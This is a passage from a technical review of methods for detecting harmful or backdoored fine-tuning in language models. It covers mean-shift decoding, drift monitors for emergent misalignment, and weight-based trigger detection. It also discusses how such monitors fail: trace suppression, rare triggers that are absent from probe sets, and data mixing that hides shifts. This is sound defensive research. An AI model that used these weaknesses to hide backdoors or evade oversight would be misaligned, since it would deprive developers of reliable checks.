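This is the basis for the paper's claim that the agent did more than twice as well on the broad objective and over 30 times better on details. The second ratio is fragile because the 1% probably represents only one or two successes. One model out of 33 would be 3%, so the 1% probably refers to the 165 individual runs. With a weaker agent, GPT-5 Chat, 60% of answers scored at least 4 with the mean-shift results and 6% without them, a ratio of ten.

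A grade of 2 is also a lenient standard for the misaligned models, because the agent only had to identify either the topic or that the advice was bad. Without sending any prompts, the agent reliably recognised harmful training data or abnormal behaviour in three of the six misaligned models.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, an outside group (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) later repeated part of this test on the three misaligned Qwen models. The agent with mean-shift results averaged 3.55 without sending any prompts, compared with 1.80 for a chat-only agent that sent five. Two newer methods, which train a language model to describe activations in words, averaged 3.18 and 2.67. The rerun used the original grading pipeline, so it supports the result but doesn't test the grading.

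Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested models that hide a secret word. In all four models, the describer named the word most reliably from formatting or system-prompt tokens that come before the user's message. Those tokens are the same in every conversation, so their displacement doesn't vary. CKA would be undefined there because centring leaves only zeros.

### Size and content

A distance and a decoded shift give different information. Suppose the unembedding row for "stocks" is (1, 0) and the row for "cake" is (0, 1). One fine-tune adds (3, 0) to every activation, and another adds (0, 3). In both cases, CKA is 1, while W₂ and MMD with a linear kernel are 3. Decoding the shift ranks "stocks" first for the first model and "cake" first for the second.

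But decoding discards the size of the shift. The logit lens normalises δ, and Patchscope rescales it to the length of a typical activation, so a shift of 0.003 would give practically the same list of tokens as a shift of 3. Any fine-tune that moves the average, even trivially, will produce some list, so it makes sense to report the length of the shift alongside the tokens.

The list also depends on the decoder. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that a middle layer may store a concept along a different direction from the one the output layer uses. They multiplied the shift by a matrix that estimates how the later layers transform it on average. This moved the right words up the list for some of their backdoored models but not for a model trained to comply with harmful requests.

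Even a correct list identifies a topic rather than a harm, because "stocks" and "investments" would presumably also appear after training on sound financial advice. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested for this kind of error by training a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts with normal answers. In one case, they compared a backdoored model only with its base and refusal words seemed to expose the backdoor, but the control showed that this wasn't a real detection.

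### Why training leaves a constant shift

Minder and colleagues attribute the shift to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by making cake-related words more likely everywhere. It doesn't have to learn when cakes are relevant, because no training example penalises it for mentioning them when they aren't.

They tested this by undoing the change along δ alone. With P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖², which projects onto the direction of δ, they replaced each fine-tuned activation with

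P h_base + (I − P) h_fine-tuned

The component along δ returns to its base value, and the rest of the activation keeps its fine-tuned value. If the shift is overfitting, this should worsen predictions on the training documents and improve them on ordinary text.

They ran the test on three small models, each trained on three sets of false facts. Replacing the component along the average shift raised loss on the training documents in all three models, so the shift was helping them predict those documents. It lowered loss on ordinary web text in the Qwen and Llama models. In the Gemma model it raised that loss slightly, but about as much as replacing the component along an unrelated direction did. For the unrelated directions, they used differences between pairs of the base model's activations, since a purely random direction might have had almost no effect on the output.

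### What happens when the training data are mixed

If this account is right, adding unrelated training text should weaken the shift, because training on that text penalises the model for mentioning cakes in the wrong place. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and added ordinary web text. As few as 4,000 extra samples weakened the traces substantially. With 40,000 extra samples, no agent averaged above a grade of 2. With 80,000, steered text was hardly closer to the training documents than ordinary output.

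Some of this reduction came from weaker learning. In the Llama model, 4,000 extra samples removed the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This effect was much smaller in the other two models. Training on fewer synthetic documents similarly weakened learning.

The misaligned models are more worrying because they can keep most of their harmful behaviour while the mean shift becomes harder to read. When the researchers retrained them with unrelated conversations mixed in, the traces became fainter, although the agent still outperformed the chat-only one. The misalignment persisted, with at most a slight drop for some topics. The choice of topic affected it far more than mixing did.

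In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) found that the models' outputs still contain usable information after mixing. Three of the four authors also worked on the original study. The method compares the scores that the two models give each possible next token on web text, then counts which tokens fine-tuning raises most often. On a small Qwen model trained on the cake facts, this gave more relevant tokens and better agent grades than the mean shift at every mixing ratio, from no web text to twice as much web text as synthetic text. But *Diff Mining* decoded the mean shift with the logit lens, which the original study had found weaker than Patchscope, so the gap may be smaller than it appears.

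They also applied the output comparison to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to adopt 52 odd biases and then hide them. The top tokens, which included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", related to at least a third of the biases. This test is closer to a realistic audit than testing a model trained on one topic, though it compares outputs rather than activations.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

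The mean shift revealed little about broad training. When Minder and colleagues compared three raw language models with their chat versions, the decoded tokens and steered text were generally no more relevant than the baselines. The one apparent exception was a set of Chinese phrases such as "under the condition". The researchers didn't have the real chat-training data, so they graded the tokens against a generic description, which could have caused them to miss a subtler trace.

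Three vision-language models trained on medical, food and satellite images fell in between. Their traces were faint, but an agent that saw only the mean-shift results still did better than a chat-only agent with 50 prompts. The mean-shift agent did worse when it could also send five prompts. It often had the right idea at first, then got sidetracked by describing imaginary images to models it could prompt only with text.

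A narrow shift can also be detected within a much larger change. When the researchers compared models trained on false facts with the original raw models, the shift also included everything chat training had changed, yet the agent did about as well as before. They take this as a warning that narrowly trained models are unrealistically easy to diagnose, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when building them for research.

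For an ordinary update, a clear readout is good evidence of a narrow theme in the training data, but a blank readout is weak evidence of safety, because a broad mixture of harmless data would also produce it. A developer can also suppress the trace on purpose. Petrowitsch and colleagues penalised backdoored models for making the backdoor's words more likely on ordinary prompts, and those words fell far down the lists from both the mean shift and the output comparison.

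If the auditor suspects a particular change, using prompts related to it can help. In the secret-word models of Blasi Núñez and colleagues, the typical squared displacement was roughly three to five times as large on prompts about the guessing game as on neutral ones.

### Splitting the displacement into features

The mean shift is one direction at each position. If fine-tuning moves medical prompts one way and legal prompts another, the average blends the two, and opposite movements cancel. A difference autoencoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on the displacements Δ, tries to separate them. The version in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) minimises

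‖Δ − Δ̂‖² + λ Σ|fⱼ|

Here Δ̂ is the reconstruction, fⱼ is the strength of feature j, and the second term pushes most strengths to zero.

A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of both models instead. The two models share the strengths fⱼ, but each has its own direction for every feature. If a feature's direction in the base model has near-zero length, researchers count the feature as new.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that a crosscoder's sparsity penalty can make a feature look new when chat training only strengthened it. In a simplified case with one feature, the crosscoder's estimate u minimises (c − u)² + λu, where c is the feature's true contribution. The solution is u = c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a true contribution of 2 in the chat model becomes 1.5, while a true contribution of 0.4 in the base model becomes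 0, so the feature appears only in the chat model. Most of the apparently new features in the paper's standard crosscoder had problems of this sort. The alternative it tests, BatchTopK, limits how many features can be active instead of penalising their size.

Crosscoders can also miss real differences, because they tend to favour features that the two models share. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses this with a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model. A blog post, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, reports that a difference autoencoder found many more chat-specific features than a crosscoder did.

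Both methods need training, but the mean shift doesn't. The cross-architecture study used 100 million pairs of activations for each comparison, whereas the mean-shift study averaged 50,000 displacements. The training hasn't clearly improved results on narrow fine-tunes. The modified crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues scored about as well as the mean-shift method on false facts and emergent misalignment, and both had perfect scores on secret words. The crosscoder reached these scores without an agent to question the models. But the comparison is rough, because the researchers used the best published scores instead of rerunning the mean-shift method.

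## Can a distance separate harmful from harmless fine-tuning?

Decoding the mean shift gives a list of words that someone has to interpret. A developer who often fine-tunes models would rather have a number and a threshold. Emergent misalignment is a good test of whether a threshold can work, because very similar training sets can differ in whether they cause it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in experiments by Betley and colleagues, training on insecure code caused it, but training on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational did not.

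Nghiem and colleagues have tested the idea most directly. They use Betley and colleagues' questions and grading to label each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. The checkpoint answers 72 open-ended questions once each, and GPT-4o scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They exclude code, refusals and incoherent answers. The misalignment rate is the share of the remaining answers that score below 30 for alignment, and they label a checkpoint dangerous if its rate is above 6%.

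This threshold depends on very few answers. If all 72 answers count, a checkpoint is classified as safe with up to four misaligned answers and as dangerous with five or more. The choice of judge seems to matter less. When Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded the answers from the final checkpoints of 36 runs, every run stayed on the same side of the threshold.

### Seven directions from the starting model

The monitor tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, Nghiem and colleagues gave the starting model five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and combined each with 30 questions. This produced 150 activations on each side. The trait direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

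d = (h̄₊ − h̄₋) / ‖h̄₊ − h̄₋‖

They then ran 115 neutral prompts through every checkpoint and computed the mean shift δ from the starting model. The reading for a trait is

δ · d / ‖h̄₀‖

where h̄₀ is the starting model's average activation on the same prompts. A checkpoint's profile is its seven readings. Any part of the mean shift that lies outside the seven directions is lost.

Persona vectors come from the same kind of contrast, between a model prompted to show a trait and one prompted to suppress it. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), adding such a vector to the activations can cause misalignment, and subtracting it can suppress misalignment. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors extracted early in pretraining still steer the finished chat model, so a direction from the starting model should still represent the same trait after a short fine-tune.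 Neutral prompts can reveal narrow training because its effects spread to other prompts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found moderate to high overlap between the activation shifts on training prompts and on evaluation prompts.

Nghiem and colleagues trained adapters for four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. The calibration runs used insecure code, harmful medical advice, a mostly harmless mixture that included compliance with harmful requests, and school mathematics. The researchers used these runs to train a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict each model's misalignment rate from the seven readings. The test runs used risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and number sequences with negative associations, and produced 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous.

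### What each detector missed

The researchers trained similar predictors on other measurements of the same checkpoints. One of these measurements was each checkpoint's position along a dominant axis, the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among the calibration profiles. A false alarm is a safe checkpoint that the detector flags.

| Input to the detector | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
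|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One "evil" persona direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the weight update, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Seven main directions of the mean shift (PCA) | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Position on the dominant axis | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Length of the mean shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
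| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The gain over using a single number depends on which seven directions are measured. With seven directions unrelated to safety, such as formality and humour, the random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and with seven random directions it missed 43.9%. Both results are worse than using the length of the mean shift alone. Honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility together gave the same decisions as all seven traits. Honesty alone missed only 2.8%, though Nghiem and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for that version. But it is hard to choose the right traits in advance. Another set of three, chosen for its worst-case performance on the calibration data, missed 63 checkpoints, including every dangerous one from Llama.

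The miss rates make size look like a worse signal than it is. The length-based detector's AUROC of 0.959 means it usually ranks dangerous checkpoints above safe ones. But it misses a dangerous checkpoint whenever it predicts a misalignment rate below 6%, even if that prediction is higher than for most safe checkpoints. One version of the autoencoder detector missed 41.9% of dangerous checkpoints despite an AUROC of 0.975. Much of the gap between the 24.0% and 1.8% miss rates could therefore come from poorly calibrated predictions rather than poor ranking.

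The safe checkpoints were also fairly easy to recognise. Of the 251, 156 came from the 12 runs on number sequences, which never became dangerous and had barely moved the activations by the end of training. The other 95 came from harmful runs before they crossed the threshold. The comparison therefore hardly tests the hardest case for a distance, harmless training that moves activations a long way.

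The paper doesn't include CKA, W₂ or MMD, even in its appendices. But the length of the mean shift is MMD with a linear kernel, so the 24.0% in effect covers one version of MMD. W₂ is always at least as large as that length, but it could be a better or worse detector. CKA ignores the mean shift, which is all the monitor uses, so it would use different information.

### Two Llama runs with the same drift

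The dominant axis accounts for 78.6% of the variation among the 48 final calibration profiles. Some of that share comes from overlap between the trait directions, since random shifts of the same lengths can produce a share of up to about 55%. Movement along the axis is mostly a drop in the harmlessness and helpfulness readings and a rise in the power-seeking reading.

In Llama and Gemma, almost all training data, including school mathematics, moved the profile this way. A rise in the "power-seeking" reading therefore does not by itself show that a model has become more power-seeking.

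Two Llama runs both moved along the axis by about 0.49 of the base activation's length, but they gave misaligned answers at very different rates. The rate was 4.0% for the model trained on insecure code and 29.2% for the one trained on subtle misinformation. Their seven readings differed, but movement along the axis is a sum of those readings with fixed weights, and different readings can give the same total. For example, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 on two traits, changes of (0.5, 0) and (0.2, 0.4) both give 0.4.

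These runs may also explain many of the misses. The calibration data included the insecure-code run, so a predictor given only the size of a shift would have learned that a large shift in Llama can be safe. Of the 52 dangerous checkpoints that the length-based detector missed, 27 came from Llama trained on subtle misinformation.

The full profile does contain the missing information, but the monitor has to detect it from small differences. Llama's profiles typically lie only about 11 degrees from the dominant axis. The insecure-code run was also used to calibrate the monitor, so the monitor's success on that run is not an independent test.

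### Harmless answers to the same prompts

Nghiem and colleagues addressed the problem of the easy safe checkpoints with a matched experiment. They used a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt. They then trained each of the four models on 1,000 reckless answers and, separately, on 1,000 safe answers to the same prompts, with three seeds each. Drift here is the length of the seven-number profile, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

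| Model | Drift, reckless answers | Drift, safe answers | Misaligned, reckless answers | Misaligned, safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56–0.57 | 0.40–0.43 | 22.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.38–0.40 | 0.11–0.13 | 21.7% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.27–0.28 | 0.18 | 7.4% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.23–0.24 | 0.08–0.09 | 26.4% | 0% |

No single threshold on drift could separate the harmful runs from the harmless ones. Fine-tuning Llama on safe answers caused 72% as much drift as fine-tuning it on reckless ones, but led to no misaligned answers. That was still more drift than reckless answers caused in any other model. Among the models trained on reckless answers, Mistral drifted least and became the most misaligned.

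Within each model, though, reckless answers always produced more drift than safe ones. Size is therefore useful evidence when it can be compared with the size of the change from a matched harmless run. Without that comparison, a large shift is little evidence of harm. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) similarly argues that looking at the size of a weight change without its direction makes damage to safety hard to isolate. Studies of refusal also show that large shifts can have harmless outcomes. In the fine-tuned models of Cao and colleagues that kept refusing, activations at the end of the chat template still moved by a median of 0.84 times the distance between the harmful and harmless averages.

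The seven-direction monitor worked fairly well on the matched runs without retraining, missing 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and raising false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones. Four of the six misses came from Qwen, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints. All six missed checkpoints had misalignment rates between 6% and 8.3%, close enough to the threshold that one or two answers could have changed the label.

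### An outside test with known doses

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) applied the published monitoring code to Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Kaplan trained both models on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that was harmful. In Qwen, the shift in the power-seeking reading from correct advice alone was about twice the additional shift from harmful answers. If both shifts were in the same direction, harmless training accounted for about two-thirds of the total, close to what Nghiem and colleagues found in Llama.

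Kaplan concludes that the readings are sensitive but not specific, because the model trained on correct advice was no less aligned on questions about its own power and resources. But when that model answered without reasoning first, the setting Kaplan used for the readings, its refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 percentage points lower than the original model's. Some of the shift in its readings may therefore reflect real damage to safety, even though the training data were harmless.

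Relative to the model trained on correct advice, the reading rose steadily with the harmful share:

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking reading, as a share of its full shift | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Drop in aligned answers, reasoning off (points) | 5 | 15 | 30 | 36 | 43 |
| Drop in aligned answers, reasoning on (points) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 12 |

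At 75%, a behavioural test with reasoning on would have shown nothing wrong, although the activations and the answers without reasoning had both changed a lot. An apparent false alarm can therefore mean that the behavioural test missed something. Readings from two runs on the same data with different seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full shift, so small differences between runs may mean nothing.

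### A distance that seems to ignore harmless training

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) describes a score that appears to need no labelled examples of harm. The method passes each prompt's displacement through a sparse autoencoder, removes features associated with writing style and takes the squared length of what is left. For a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the score separated versions trained on medical data with 1% harmful advice from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000. The AUROC was about 0.5 for versions trained on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens.

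There are reasons to doubt that the distance separates harmful from harmless fine-tuning. The gap between contaminated and clean models was 3.28 standard deviations with 1% harmful data and 3.67 with 20%, so twenty times as much harmful data made little difference. If the score mainly measured harmful content, it would probably have risen more. In Kaplan's Qwen model, by contrast, 7.5% harmful data left the power-seeking reading essentially unchanged. The main tests also used prompts from the training domain, medicine. If the controls used those prompts too, a legal persona might not have shown up on them.

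Parekh compares the score with the unfiltered length of the displacement (0.96 against 0.88) on a separate task, recognising harmful prompts. That result doesn't show whether filtering helps to recognise a contaminated model.

### Where the seven-direction monitor breaks down

The monitor needs labelled calibration runs, including dangerous ones. Nghiem and colleagues used 48 runs with 624 checkpoints, and each checkpoint needed its own behavioural test. They later refitted the monitor without any harmful-advice data and tested it on the advice runs. It missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when the calibration set still included the reckless sports data, and 68.0% when those data were also removed. That removal left three dangerous calibration examples for Llama and none for Qwen or Gemma, and the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint from all three models. The 1.8% in the main test partly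 reflects how similar the datasets were, since the calibration set included harmful medical advice and some of the subtle misinformation was also medical.

The random forest transferred unpredictably to new models. Without new calibration, it caught every dangerous checkpoint from the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, with 7.4% false alarms, but missed all 55 from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Calibrating on Qwen's own runs reduced the misses to 16.4%.

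When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the monitor missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints, although its AUROC was still 0.93. Full fine-tuning moved the activations to their final position within 10 steps, versus about 60 with an adapter, and the predicted misalignment rates were too low.

Long harmless training causes the opposite error, false alarms. The researchers trained the models on Alpaca for 626 steps. Misalignment never rose above 6%, but an alarm based only on the dominant axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Adding the number of training steps to that alarm and calibrating it on another long harmless run cut false alarms to at most 2.8% in each model. The revised alarm also flagged every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice. The same additions worked badly with the seven readings, where one version flagged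 95% of the harmless Llama checkpoints. A predictor that uses more directions has more ways to misclassify ordinary training as dangerous when the conditions change.

The monitor also gives little advance warning. In four of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, it fired before the misalignment rate crossed 6%. It fired at the same checkpoint as the crossing in 16 runs and afterwards in the other four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. The monitor's main benefit is that a developer can run the expensive behavioural test only on flagged checkpoints.

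When the starting model was already misaligned, the original monitor never flagged a checkpoint. It measures change from the starting model, so its readings begin at zero however badly that model behaves. After recalibration, it flagged every checkpoint when the threshold was 15% or lower. At a threshold of 20%, it missed 19% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 38% of safe ones.

Any distance from the starting model has this problem, so a model of unknown history needs a different kind of check. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) examined how 14 models separate harmful from harmless content in their activations. Removing safety training altered this structure, but how it changed depended on the removal method, so one threshold may not detect every method.

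## What happens when the change shows only on rare inputs?

Neutral prompts can reveal emergent misalignment because its effects are broad. With a backdoor, most or all of a probe set can look normal.

### How a rare change disappears into the average

Suppose a researcher knows which direction in activation space to check, and the prompts' positions along it have a standard deviation of 1. If fine-tuning moves a fraction p of the prompts by c along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged, the average position over the probe set moves by only pc.

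In an unpaired comparison, each model gets its own random sample of N prompts. Each average has a variance of 1/N, so the difference between them has a standard error of √(2/N). A one-sided test at the 5% level needs a difference of 1.645 standard errors. To pass the test 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.842 standard errors larger. Setting pc equal to (1.645 + 0.842)√(2/N) gives

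N = 12.4 / (pc)²

With c = 1, the test needs 13 prompts per model if fine-tuning affects all of them and about 124,000 if it affects 1% of them. These numbers assume that the prompts are independent, that the spread is known and equal in both models, and that the researcher didn't choose the direction using the same data.

Pairing removes the variation between prompts. What remains is the ordinary variation in displacement, with standard deviation s, plus the spread that the affected prompts themselves create:

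N = 6.2 (s² + p(1 − p)c²) / (pc)²

This table uses c = 1 and s = 0.1. The last column gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of including at least one affected prompt.

| Share affected | Unpaired, per model | Paired | To include one affected prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1,237 | 62 | 16 |
| 1% | 124,000 | 1,231 | 161 |
| 0.1% | 12.4 million | 68,000 | 1,609 |

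The benefit of pairing depends on s. If fine-tuning also scatters the unaffected prompts with s = 1, a paired test still needs about 62,000 prompts when 1% are affected, half as many as an unpaired test.

When s is small, the largest displacements are a better measure than the average. With s = 0.1, an affected prompt moves ten times as far as the usual variation, so one such prompt is enough to reveal the change. Statisticians call the general problem detecting a sparse mixture. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) defines a sparse mixture as a sample where a small share of the points comes from a different distribution. The test in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* computes a p-value for each point and checks whether there are more small p-values than chance would produce.

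In a simplified example, suppose 1% of 1,000 prompts move by four times the ordinary variation in displacement. A test of the average would detect this about 36% of the time. A test that counts prompts more than three standard deviations out would detect it about 99% of the time, because there would be about ten such prompts, compared with one or two in an unaffected model. If the shift is both rare and weak enough, however, no test can distinguish the affected model from an unaffected one.

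### When no prompt comes near the trigger

If p is zero in the probe set, a larger sample of the same kind of prompt doesn't help. Every distance in the earlier sections depends only on the activation matrices X and Y. Suppose two models fine-tuned from the same base, one with a backdoor and one without, produce the same activations on every probe prompt. Y is then the same for both, so their CKA, W₂, MMD and displacement from the base are the same.

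Real backdoors often leave some trace on ordinary text. But Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, deliberately created pairs of models that nearly agree on harmless text. They trained a clean public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations across the layers at the last token of each of about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. Because these prompts didn't trigger the hidden behaviour, the training didn't push the clean model to learn it. They then measured the remaining gap between the two models on new prompts.

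In one test, the suspect misbehaved when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. The two models' activations on the 518 groups of test prompts typically differed by a cosine distance of about 0.002. On prompts that triggered the behaviour, the gap was 204 standard deviations above its level on harmless prompts. Across all eight backdoored suspects, this increase ranged from 7 to 205 standard deviations. Close agreement on harmless text is therefore weak evidence that two models agree elsewhere.

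The gap also widened on some prompts that resembled the trigger but did not set off the behaviour. The group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group. If an auditor had pooled all 518 groups, this one would have raised the average by only about 0.01 standard deviations. Scoring each group separately is a conditional comparison that an auditor can make without knowing in advance which group matters.

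The researchers also point to a group about obsession with other fictional franchises, which scored 2.7, but one or two of the 518 groups would score that high by chance. When they ran the procedure on a model trained without a backdoor, the highest-scoring groups shared no clear theme, and most of those scores fell when the researchers repeated the matching with different prompts.

The neighbourhood effect can help only if the trigger has a meaning that other prompts can share. In two suspect models, the trigger was an arbitrary string of characters, which has no meaning to share. The groups of prompts that stood out for those models were harmful requests, probably because the poisoning had also changed the models' refusal behaviour. An auditor could tell from this that something was wrong, but not what the trigger was.

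Haselhorst and colleagues wrote the test groups with a language model that knew nothing about the backdoors, but they asked for a few groups close to the triggers. An auditor's prompts might contain nothing that close to a trigger. The suspect models all had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the signal was much weaker when the clean model came from a different family. A flaw that both models share would cancel out. The researchers warn that a clean result doesn't prove a model is safe.

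### Contaminated data are a different problem

Parekh's CANARY score achieves a perfect AUROC when 1% of the training data is contaminated, but this doesn't show that it can detect a change that appears on only 1% of prompts. A small amount of bad medical advice may slightly shift the activations on every medical prompt, which would mean a small c and a p close to 1. A backdoor can have the opposite pattern. Haselhorst and colleagues trained backdoors with the trigger in about 5% of the examples, but hardly any ordinary prompt would contain it.

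Parekh's probe sets contained only 10 to 30 medical prompts. If fine-tuning had changed the activations on only 1% of medical prompts, a set of 30 would have had a 26% chance of including at least one affected prompt. Good detection with so few prompts suggests that the change was common within that domain. The result is not evidence that CANARY would detect a trigger missing from the probe set.

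The abstract reports the 1% result for four architectures, but the detailed results at 1% cover only the main model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. At 5% contamination, the AUROC was at least 0.95 for three of the four models and about 0.82 for SmolLM2-1.7B. The AUROC was also lower, between 0.82 and 0.86, when Parekh trained a small low-rank adapter for the Qwen model instead of all its weights. This limitation is important because adapters are a common way to fine-tune. The largest of the four models had about 2 billion parameters.

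The AUROC also seems to compare scores from individual prompts, pooled over an unspecified number of training runs, so it doesn't show how often the method would flag a new, harmless fine-tune. To set a threshold, an auditor needs the original base model and at least one fine-tune known to be clean, ideally trained on similar data.

Parekh's formula for the lowest contamination rate the method can detect assumes that the score rises in proportion to the harmful share. With the published values for the Qwen model, 1% contamination should raise the score by 0.25, less than half the standard deviation of 0.59 among clean scores. That would give an AUROC of about 0.62. The measured difference was far larger and hardly depended on the harmful share. Since the formula doesn't fit the model it was based on, we can't use it to predict how well the method would work on larger models.

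The autoencoder didn't clearly beat a simpler comparison of outputs either. On the separate task of recognising harmful prompts, CANARY scored 0.96 and beat the unfiltered displacement. But the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, which measures how much their predictions differ and needs no autoencoder, also scored 0.96. Parekh argues that the autoencoder's advantage is showing which features changed. Suppressing a few of those features in a contaminated model reduced harmful answers from 70% to 10%.

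### Finding directions in the weights

Fine-tuning changes the weights whether or not anyone runs a prompt that shows the effect. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use this to find suspicious directions without any triggering data. For each matrix that writes into the residual stream, they subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights and decompose the difference:

ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

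Each vᵢ is a pattern in the matrix's input, uᵢ is the direction the change adds to the matrix's output when that pattern is present, and σᵢ is the strength of that addition. The method keeps the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer.

A trigger can produce a strong direction in the weight change even if ordinary users never type it. When training repeatedly adjusts a matrix for the same input v, every adjustment has the form gvᵀ, where g is the error signal. The sum also has this form, so the whole change lies along the single input direction v. Real training examples differ, but those that share a trigger should change the weights in similar ways.

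Zhong and Raghunathan run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. They flag a new input if its similarity to any direction falls outside the range recorded for that direction. If n conversations, including the new one, come from the same distribution, the new one has a 1/n chance of setting the highest value along a direction and the same chance of setting the lowest. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most 2t/n, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The observed false-alarm rates were below 1%.

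They also compared the method with displacement length on five models that other researchers had given backdoors during preference training. All the test prompts were harmful requests, with or without the trigger. The displacement threshold flagged the 2% of ordinary prompts with the largest displacements.

| Model | Weight directions, with trigger | Displacement length, with trigger | Displacement length, without trigger |
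|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 39% |
| 2 | 100% | 96% | 85% |
| 3 | 100% | 12% | 72% |
| 4 | 100% | 52% | 73% |
| 5 | 100% | 20% | 70% |

In three of the models, displacement length flagged harmful requests more often without the trigger than with it. The training had also strengthened refusal, which moved activations on ordinary harmful requests. Displacement length combines this shift and the trigger's effect into one number, while the weight directions can separate them. So displacement length may not pick out triggered prompts even when the probe set contains them.

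The weight-based method was less reliable in some other tests. It flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations in eight of nine sets of backdoored models, but only 67% in the other. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low result to trigger words that were common in the ordinary conversations, but a rerun with different words reached only 70%. An appendix table, apparently from different runs than the main results, lists rates from 17% to 100% for fully fine-tuned models after the backdoor had formed.

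An auditor who finds a direction may still not know what it does. The monitor can catch a trigger when someone first uses it, but before release the auditor has to interpret each direction from the conversations that score highest on it. If none of those conversations contains the trigger, the auditor may see nothing suspicious.

Decoding the directions into words avoids this problem. Petrowitsch and colleagues did so with a refined version of the matrix they had used to decode the mean shift. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten words included one related to the hidden behaviour. However, they knew which word to look for, and all the tests used versions of one 4-billion-parameter model.

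Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger itself by calculating how strongly the weight change in the early layers responds to each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless because they correlate at 0.78 even between two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model. Khilar compared each token's score with its usual range across a few clean fine-tunes. After this correction, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two models with fewer than 500 million parameters.

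When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their base values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the trace did not cause the behaviour. The training task was also artificial, consisting of questions about capital cities.

A classifier can also learn to recognise backdoored weights from examples. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, summarised each adapter in 20 numbers describing the strengths of its directions. Their classifier correctly labelled every test adapter in three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters, but training it required labelled examples of poisoned adapters. Such methods may not carry over to larger models. Khilar cites a study in which the AUROC of weight-based detection fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

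## How should a measurement be set up so that its result can be trusted?

Every fine-tune changes a model, so a distance above zero is not informative by itself. The measurement should test whether the model changed more, or in a different way, than it would have after comparable harmless training. This requires a set of harmless fine-tunes of the same base model as a reference.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar argument about interpretability in general. Many methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, so the paper recommends testing each finding against a system that lacks the mechanism the finding describes. It describes beating a randomised network as a low bar. For fine-tuning, comparison with a matched harmless run is a stricter test.

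### Building the reference

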